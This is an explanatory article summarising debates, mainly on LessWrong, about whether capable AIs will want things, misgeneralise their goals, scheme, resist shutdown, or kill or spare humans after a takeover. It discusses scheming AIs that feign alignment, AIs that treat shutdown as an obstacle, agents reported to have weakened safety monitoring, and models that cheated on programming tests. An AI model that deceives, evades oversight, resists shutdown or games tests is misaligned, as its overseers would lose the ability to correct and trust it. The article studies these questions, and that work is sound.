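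Christiano also expects more powerful systems to want things more, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in very varied situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. On this view, general competence matters more than the length of the task, and every new model provides some evidence. He thought Soares should already have changed his mind a little, and asked him to name a task that AI could not do without wanting things. He found foreshadowing a poor example, since a writer can decide on the ending first and add the hints afterwards.

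Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, also asked for predictions and offered some of his own. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. The readers would not know which was which, and language models could judge instead if they usually agreed with such readers. If AI managed this, he was 85 per cent confident that a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most of an agent's persistence to come from the scaffold. One commenter replied that the whole dispute was about "tool-like", which science was far from being able to define. Turner answered that a bet needs only judges, and that they could poll researchers on how much a system seems to want things. If nobody could recognise wanting, he did not see how Soares could tell that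 GPT lacked it.

Turner's bet remains hard to settle. *AutoFiction*, a research platform for long AI-written fiction, hosts 41 books and collects reviews, comments and reading times. Its readers found interesting descriptions and concepts in the novels, though they qualified their praise. The books show that AI can produce whole books, but reviews and reading times cannot replace the blind comparison Turner had in mind. They are also not evidence of whether the system that wrote a book wanted anything.

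### Would the AI want what its makers intended?

Soares supports his second claim with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, and it produced creatures who want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. In ancestral conditions, satisfying those wants also spread genes, so aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans wanted to spread their genes. Humans later invented birth control, which let them pursue their wants without doing so. Soares expects an AI to acquire a similar mix of wants that coincided with the intended goal during training, and he thinks it very unlikely to acquire exactly that goal.

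One reader doubted that attentive aliens would have made the mistake, since an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE already contains contraceptive recipes. If the reader is right, the mismatch was real but a careful observer could have noticed it early. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book Soares later wrote with Yudkowsky, objects more generally that the two rely on extended metaphors and offer no theory that data could refute.

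Experiments can produce goal misgeneralization on a small scale. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and did so even when the coin was elsewhere. The researchers also found that putting the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem. Birth control is a larger example of the same failure, but evolution had no mechanism for detecting it and adjusting the training, whereas developers can do both, provided that they think of the situation in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

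A second argument for Soares's claim is that the training fits many goals besides the one the makers intended. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked a version of this argument from Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that almost any goal could motivate a schemer to behave well in training, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training should be expected to produce one.

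Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example was a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of ways to assign answers to all 100 million possible problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get almost all the other problems wrong. Yet trained networks do get new sums right. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks that fail to generalize do exist by deliberately making image classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These classifiers lay close to the good ones in the space of possible parameters, but ordinary training did not produce them.

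Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. They also deny that an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour. In their view, a goal is a convenient description of what a system does, so training only needs to produce the right behaviour in all the situations an AI is likely to meet. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

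Soares also defines wanting by behaviour, so he can accept much of their account of what goals are. He disagrees about which situations an AI is likely to meet. He is concerned with an AI that has left training and must become smarter and invent new tools to solve harder problems. Good results on new sums or photographs do not settle how such a system would behave, though the success of ordinary training is evidence against any general rule that networks fail to learn what people teach them.

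Byrnes later defended a version of the argument that counts settings of a network's parameters. Many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, because a simple rule leaves more of the parameters free to take any value. This version therefore predicts that networks will learn addition. But it does not favour the intended goal, because "helpfulness" takes more specifying than a rule that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory. For an AI able to scheme, every goal also fits the training data perfectly, because giving the right answers serves them all. Byrnes accepted that the argument provides almost no evidence about systems that cannot scheme, and he thought the coin-collecting AI was far too simple to scheme. He also granted that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against an AI learning to deceive.

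*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026) takes a position between the two. It uses the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint anywhere in the disc. Similarly, the share of AI goals that are friendly depends on how one describes the space of goals. In the discussion that followed, the author granted that counting gives some evidence, but compared it with counting all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse. Hardly any of those animals would have legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether training selects for harmlessness as readily as evolution selects for legs, and one cannot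 find out by counting.

Even if Soares is right that an AI will not have exactly the intended goal, how far off the goal is still matters. A shopping agent that slightly overvalues low prices has the wrong goal in his sense. To show that a wrong goal leads to catastrophe, he needs a further argument about what a powerful AI would do to people whose wishes it does not share.

### Would it resist being shut down?

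By the time operators discover that their AI is pursuing the wrong thing and try to stop it, Soares writes, they have built something that excels at noticing and dealing with problems in its plans, and "you're just another wrench". He is applying an older idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that some of the same steps are useful for very different goals. Avoiding being switched off is one such step, because an AI that is off can't pursue any goal.

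One commenter began to put this in terms of probability. An AI can give in to any set of obstacles that arises in at most 1 per cent of cases and still succeed 99 per cent of the time. If operators interrupt one job in a thousand, the AI can obey every time and keep almost all of its success rate. High performance on long tasks therefore does not require resistance to shutdown. Soares can reply that an AI good at removing a thousand kinds of obstacle will probably remove the next kind too, unless something in its training makes interruption different. The dispute is then about whether developers can create that exception.

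When LessWrong's members reviewed the posts of 2023, Byrnes voted strongly against including *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* among the best. He thought it had the air of an argument for doom without mentioning the real reasons for hope, and he listed three:

- An AI's desire to act with integrity may outweigh its desire to finish the task, as he had argued in reply to "Deep Deceptiveness".
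- Developers might build the want to finish in such a way that betraying them never comes to look attractive, even in new circumstances. Greenblatt's hourly reviews are one attempt at this. Byrnes thinks the idea is sound in principle but has doubts about putting it into practice.
- People can decline to build AIs that pursue long goals on their own, and keep a person involved in the decisions.

Declining to build them is close to what Soares himself asks for, at least until somebody knows how to give such a machine the right goals. Seth Herd expected people to turn any capable question-answering system into an agent very quickly, because doing things for users is more useful than giving them advice. His point weakens the hope that people will hold back, but not the other two hopes.

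Belrose and Pope give a reason to doubt that wanting leads so directly to cunning. They imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. If the software searches through vastly more plans, it finds absurd ones that happen to get extreme scores, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than starting to blackmail the hospital's managers. Searching harder for a high score can thus make a system useless before it makes it dangerous. However, Soares's argument is about systems that have to carry out a plan and recover when it fails, which this software never has to do.

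Wants also differ in how hard an agent works to keep them. Another reader compared many human desires to a pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes without resistance when they are not. Someone replied that the owner's wish for money and status lasts much longer than the business. An AI could have similar temporary aims and drop each one when told to, but observers would still need to know whether those aims served a more permanent one.

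### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 show

AI has become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote these essays. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human professional, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, a more than thousandfold increase. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

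These results show that AI is no longer hopeless at long tasks, so half of the observation Soares was answering no longer holds. They are weaker evidence about whether AI wants things. A task that takes a person a long time may contain few surprises, and the Remote Labor Index scores the finished work without recording what the agent did when something went wrong. An agent that completes many different projects also does well on Christiano's test, because the same model pursues whichever goal the client sets. This is compatible with Soares's first claim, but the wanting it shows is the controllable kind Kokotajlo described.

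In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. It said the cause might be benign over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. If over-persistence is the cause, the agents were pursuing their assigned work too stubbornly and treated a safeguard as an obstacle. That would support the third of Soares's claims but not the second, since an AI can override its operators while trying to do exactly what they asked. It would also mean choosing an AI's goal through the prompt is not enough to keep it under control.

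To show that an AI has a goal of its own, researchers would need to find it seeking the same unassigned outcome in unrelated tasks, especially when this made its assigned work worse. The coin-collecting AI did have a goal that nobody intended, but it was a simple goal within a single game. The models that Baker and colleagues caught cheating on programming tasks are more like the ones companies now sell. They pursued a passing score when their users wanted a working program. This fits both Christiano's expectation that AIs will want reward or something that goes with it and Soares's prediction that they will want things correlated with the intended goal. But a passing score is a goal tied to the task at hand, so cheating to get one does not show that a model carries a goal of its own from one task to the next.

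## Whether an AI would care about others, or spare humans

In the spring of 2023 Soares wrote two essays, each arguing against a different hope that an AI with the wrong goals might still turn out tolerably. One hope is that the AI might fill the universe with minds that enjoy lives of their own, so that something good would come of the future even though humans had lost control of it. The other is that an AI with no interest in anyone's happiness might still leave people on Earth alone, because it would gain too little by killing them. Paul Christiano, Soares's most persistent critic on this subject, mostly accepted the essays' literal claims but objected to what readers would take from them.

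### Would AI value what broad-minded people value?

People often ask Soares what is so special about the human values he says AI must share, and suspect him of wanting the universe for creatures like himself. In "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" (2023), he replies that he would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could hardly follow. But he expects AI to make the future bleak, with no fun or wonder for anybody.

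Soares distinguishes his personal tastes from his cosmopolitan values, meaning his wish that other minds, however alien, get what they want. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever they enjoy instead. He doesn't mind whether an AI picks up his taste for vanilla, but he does mind whether it picks up his cosmopolitan values. Although these values concern everyone, he argues that they are as much a human trait as the taste for vanilla, and that an AI will not acquire them just by becoming clever. He thinks his opponents mistake his position for a demand that AIs share his personal tastes, while they assume that any clever mind will come to care about everyone.

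He illustrates this with two parables. In one, humans who have spread among the stars meet the drones of an Ant Queen and greet them as fellow sentient beings. The drones answer that they would like to kill the humans and take their resources for the queen, but propose trade because the humans are too strong. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings respect one another's desires, the drones reply that this is a human idea.

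In the other, two engineers are turning up the computing power on a language model. One of them is reassured by the thought that its values probably won't be simple. The model becomes superintelligent, burns all life on Earth for fuel and spreads from star to star, staging puppet shows in which humanlike figures perform odd dances that satisfy drives left over from training. No two shows are alike, but nobody is there to enjoy them, which is why Soares thinks complex values are no safeguard.

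Christiano called the essay's literal claim trivially true, but he thought the parables were compelling because the AI kills everyone and its values still sound silly. He also thought Soares was wrong to read the economist Robin Hanson and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton as assuming that whatever a clever AI chooses to do will be good.

Christiano described a more defensible position. On this view, humans and AIs probably want different things, and humans would do better by their own standards if they got their way. But humans should not go to any length to get it, least of all by keeping AIs as slaves forever. Humans would not want such treatment if the positions were reversed, and they have benefited from changes in values that their ancestors would have disliked. When Christiano asked him, Sutton agreed that human minds running on computers would be better successors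 than AI, all else being equal. As Christiano understood him, Sutton finds alignment research morally horrifying because he thinks it leads in practice to a slave society.

Soares called this a fine summary, probably better than he would have written, and said he had been missing the argument from reversed positions. He had meant the puppet shows as a reply to people who expect an AI's strange projects to be worth something. That reply works only if the AI has no life of its own, which a story cannot establish.

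Other readers suggested how AI might acquire cosmopolitan values with little effort. Humans may care about others because they evolved among neighbours with whom cooperation was useful, and then came to value cooperation for its own sake. Developers could train many AIs together in settings that reward cooperation. One reader imagined an AI made up of competing specialists that eventually adopt their own coexistence as a goal, in which case the values would come "free". Soares's essay is compatible with much of this. When someone suspected him of preparing to treat "not free" as "not cheap", he replied that these were separate claims and that he was not implying the second.

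The cooperative route has a limit, however. The Ant Queen's drones trade with the humans because the humans are strong. Similarly, an AI that learns to get along with its equals learns to respect those who can retaliate, and humans could not retaliate against a superintelligence. They would benefit only if the AI extended that respect to the weak, as people partly have.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

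An AI without any cosmopolitan values might still find humans useful. Katja Grace's *We don't trade with ants* (AI Impacts, 2023) examines a popular comparison between humans facing a superintelligence and ants facing humans. Ants could do valuable work, such as mending things in places people cannot reach, and they would be cheap to hire, since a million of them eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 of sugar. People cannot force ants to do most of this work, and they cannot bargain with ants because they cannot talk to them, a barrier that does not exist between humans and AIs.

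Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in April 2023 partly in response. He argued that if an AI is wholly indifferent to humans and to sentient life in general, it will destroy them.

Part of Soares's case is that living things contain a good deal of energy that an AI could use. He recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. That is little compared with the Sun's whole output, but the AI can use both, as long as it gets more energy from living things than it uses to collect it. Extra energy early on would also let it expand sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

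An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would leave Earth to freeze, killing people even if it never attacked them. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

Soares doubts that trade would save humans, because an AI that can rearrange atoms well enough can take people apart and build a better trading partner, or a machine that needs no payment. The number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them. Soares agrees that an AI would keep humans if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make from them. But he thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is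 almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In this essay he only points to where others have argued for that.

Many commenters wanted to discuss this point. Soares, with some exasperation, added a note at the top of the essay saying it was about a truly indifferent AI, and acknowledged that the conditional alone does not show that everyone will die.

One commenter also challenged the argument about rivals, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans, so an AI with any reason to keep people could also watch them.

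### How little it would cost to spare people

Christiano thought Soares had left out the deciding question of how much an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of this gain would come from saving time, since keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. He considered the energy in living things negligible by comparison. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 and a billionth is $100,000. Christiano thought humanity would spend much more than $100 a year on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods that people are fairly sure do not exist.

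Sparing humans would take so few resources that even a very faint preference about their survival would decide whether an AI did it. An AI that slightly wanted people to live would spare them, and one that slightly wanted them gone would kill them even if it had no use for their atoms.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. He had other causes in mind:

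- AIs fighting one another might strip the Earth for a lead of a few days. Such a lead adds almost nothing to the total, but it could decide who gets most of it.
- A fairly weak AI might kill many people while seizing power, for instance by carrying out threats.
- An AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre, or be too impatient to accept a month's delay.

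He thought each of these more likely than death from pure indifference.

Soares did not expect long wars between AIs, because he thought one could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, which he counted as killing the originals. He also found it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens, and said most people he meets would call that death as well. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dying, so Christiano's 50 per cent is not directly comparable with Soares's expectation that everyone will die.

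Another commenter thought this raised a problem of honesty, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, while Soares cares mainly about the galaxies. The commenter argued that Soares should check his forecast of near-certain death especially carefully, since it frightens people who would not be frightened by the loss of the galaxies, and compared him to a climate activist who says that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, but he later told Christiano that he was somewhat persuaded and might mention the stored brains in footnotes.

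Christiano also sees a chance that people could in effect bargain for their survival. Suppose humans who succeed in aligning AI run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that spare people. A real AI that cannot rule out being in such a simulation then has a reason to spare people too, and doing so would take few of its resources. Soares considers such schemes relatively implausible. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found arguments of this kind better than the argument from kindness, but a little circular. Humans can make the offer only if they have some chance of solving alignment, and the offer is supposed to help when they fail to solve it.

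### Would an AI be slightly kind?

In the comments on "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", Christiano asked only whether an AI would be slightly kind, meaning that it would have a very small preference for respecting the wishes of weaker beings that already exist. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations.

Humans are the only example of an intelligent mind, and Christiano thinks they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on slight kindness. Anyone who is confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is therefore confident that it will be at least a million times less kind than people. Kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it, so the difficulty of producing it on purpose does not show that AIs will lack it. Christiano also argued that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances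 for one of them to be kind, and that such a small preference uses too few resources for selection to remove it.

One reply is that humans are singling out their own peculiarities after the fact, like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano accepted that this would be a fair criticism of someone who predicted that AI will like art because humans do. But he argued that people did not pick the question of kindness to suit themselves, because any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind.

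Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict others, and religion. Christiano thought the length of the list counted against Yudkowsky's argument, because if many separate causes can each add some kindness, other minds will probably have some such causes too. Language models learn to imitate people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for appearing kind. He did find it compelling that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas training continues as an AI becomes smarter. If training often made kindness a serious disadvantage, the AI would eventually lose it.

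Soares doubted that humans are slightly kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish become wiser beings who understand friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it friendship rather than grant its wishes. An AI would have its own idea of improvement, and people might find the result as bad as death. Even an AI that sincerely tried to satisfy people would face awkward choices, such as whether to grant wishes that only the most careful people could survive, or whether to let a baby grow up.

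Christiano answered that ordinary people consult those they are trying to help, and try something else if the creatures hate the proposal. He argued that a helper doesn't need a complete theory of what humans would want after ideal reflection to learn that they don't want to be murdered. Soares was thinking of a subtler failure, in which people agree to each of a series of steps and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the outset. Another reader asked why a helper worried about this would not leave the creatures alone. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, suggested that non-interference is a good first approximation to slight kindness.

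Christiano makes the better case in this exchange on whether people would die. Soares's examples show many ways help could go wrong, but most of them leave somebody alive to be harmed. Soares himself said the conversation had made him somewhat more inclined to think an AI would keep people alive but warp them. He was not sure he would put more than 90 per cent on his own view that they would die.

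Habryka raised a different doubt, that an AI might have something like kindness at a human level of ability but lose it on reflection. A mind that thought hard about kindness might see no reason to favour beings who happen to exist over better ones it could create, or might direct its kindness towards an idealised human whom few people would recognise. He compared this with how modern people give nothing to ancient gods and don't feel that they have abandoned a value, because they no longer believe the concept describes anything. A superintelligence might see "weak beings with preferences" as a similarly confused idea.

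Christiano read this as a prediction about what humans would do after long thought, and he did not believe they would give up 99 per cent of their kindness. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that an AI with any kindness at the start would guide its own reflection towards a recognisably kind result. Habryka replied that the result might satisfy the AI and still horrify him. He had watched people reason their way to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, through steps they endorsed but he found appalling. This resembles the earlier dispute over whether an AI could want to be honest, since both depend on which desires an AI would choose to keep.

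Ngo also complained about overconfidence among people on his own side. When they said with more than 90 per cent confidence that everyone would die, he felt obliged to distance himself publicly, which he thought was bad for everyone. He offered to speak up more often against bad arguments that both groups reject if the pessimists applied stricter standards to this claim. Habryka told him to just say where he disagreed, because coalitions should rest mainly on shared standards of reasoning and ethics.

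One commenter feared that Christiano's talk of kindness and a 50 per cent chance of death would make readers too optimistic, because they might picture a small utopia in the other half of cases. The commenter argued that an AI with a trillionth part of kindness could also have a trillionth part that enjoys its enemies' suffering. Christiano replied that he had also warned of losing control over the future, and that he did not see a close link between misaligned AI and much worse outcomes. He thought AI training favours spite far less than human evolution did.

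### The debate since 2024

In September 2024 Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would not leave even a little sunlight for Earth. The planet intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, yet Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. The example refutes the view that an AI would spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. But Christiano's argument also requires the AI to care slightly about humans, and rich people spend more than that fraction of their wealth on things they care slightly about.

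Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, thought the old dispute was unresolved and its participants were tired of it. He collected their comments that month and asked for the best arguments on whether AI would be "slightly nice". Seth Herd answered that the earlier debate had considered all possible minds, and that people should focus on the AIs companies will probably build first. He argued that these will learn from human writing and from training that rewards helpfulness, which makes slight kindness more likely even if alignment mostly fails. He did not know whether that kindness would last once an AI began revising its own goals. Another reader was less reassured, because the humans an AI learns from include Stalin as well as the Buddha.

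Competition could also gradually eliminate slight kindness. If many AIs build successors and compete for resources, those that spend nothing on humans will tend to spread. Kind AIs would have to survive until AIs learned to coordinate or one of them gained an unbeatable lead.

Farm animals are a harder case for Christiano. People may well spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they spend far more on meat, eggs and cheese. A weak preference decides the outcome only when no stronger one opposes it. If an AI wanted humans or the Earth for some purpose, it could be slightly kind and still treat people terribly. Christiano includes such conflicts in his 50 per cent.

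Ryan Greenblatt gave more detailed estimates in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He first estimated that if a misaligned AI took over, there was a 50 per cent chance it would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-in-three chance it would kill everyone. This implies about a one-in-three chance of extinction. He later lowered the chance that it would kill more than 99 per cent of people to perhaps 20 per cent, and put the chance that it would kill more than half at perhaps 40 per cent. He did not count cases in which an AI preserves people's brains and revives them later, or lets everyone live out a normal lifespan and then ends human civilisation. He called his first estimates extremely rough, and said it would be insane to depend on an AI's mercy.

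Joe Carlsmith had earlier described niceness much as Christiano does, as giving some weight to other beings' preferences in themselves. In late 2025 he replied to Soares and Yudkowsky's book with a different argument. The book predicts that AIs will have a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would leave nothing of value. Carlsmith argued that an AI with alien motives can still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. Its makers would not need to give it values fit for ruling the universe, because it would never try to rule it. However, they would need to know that it will still obey the first time it could successfully refuse. Soares's story of Bob the mock dictator is about how hard that is to learn in advance.
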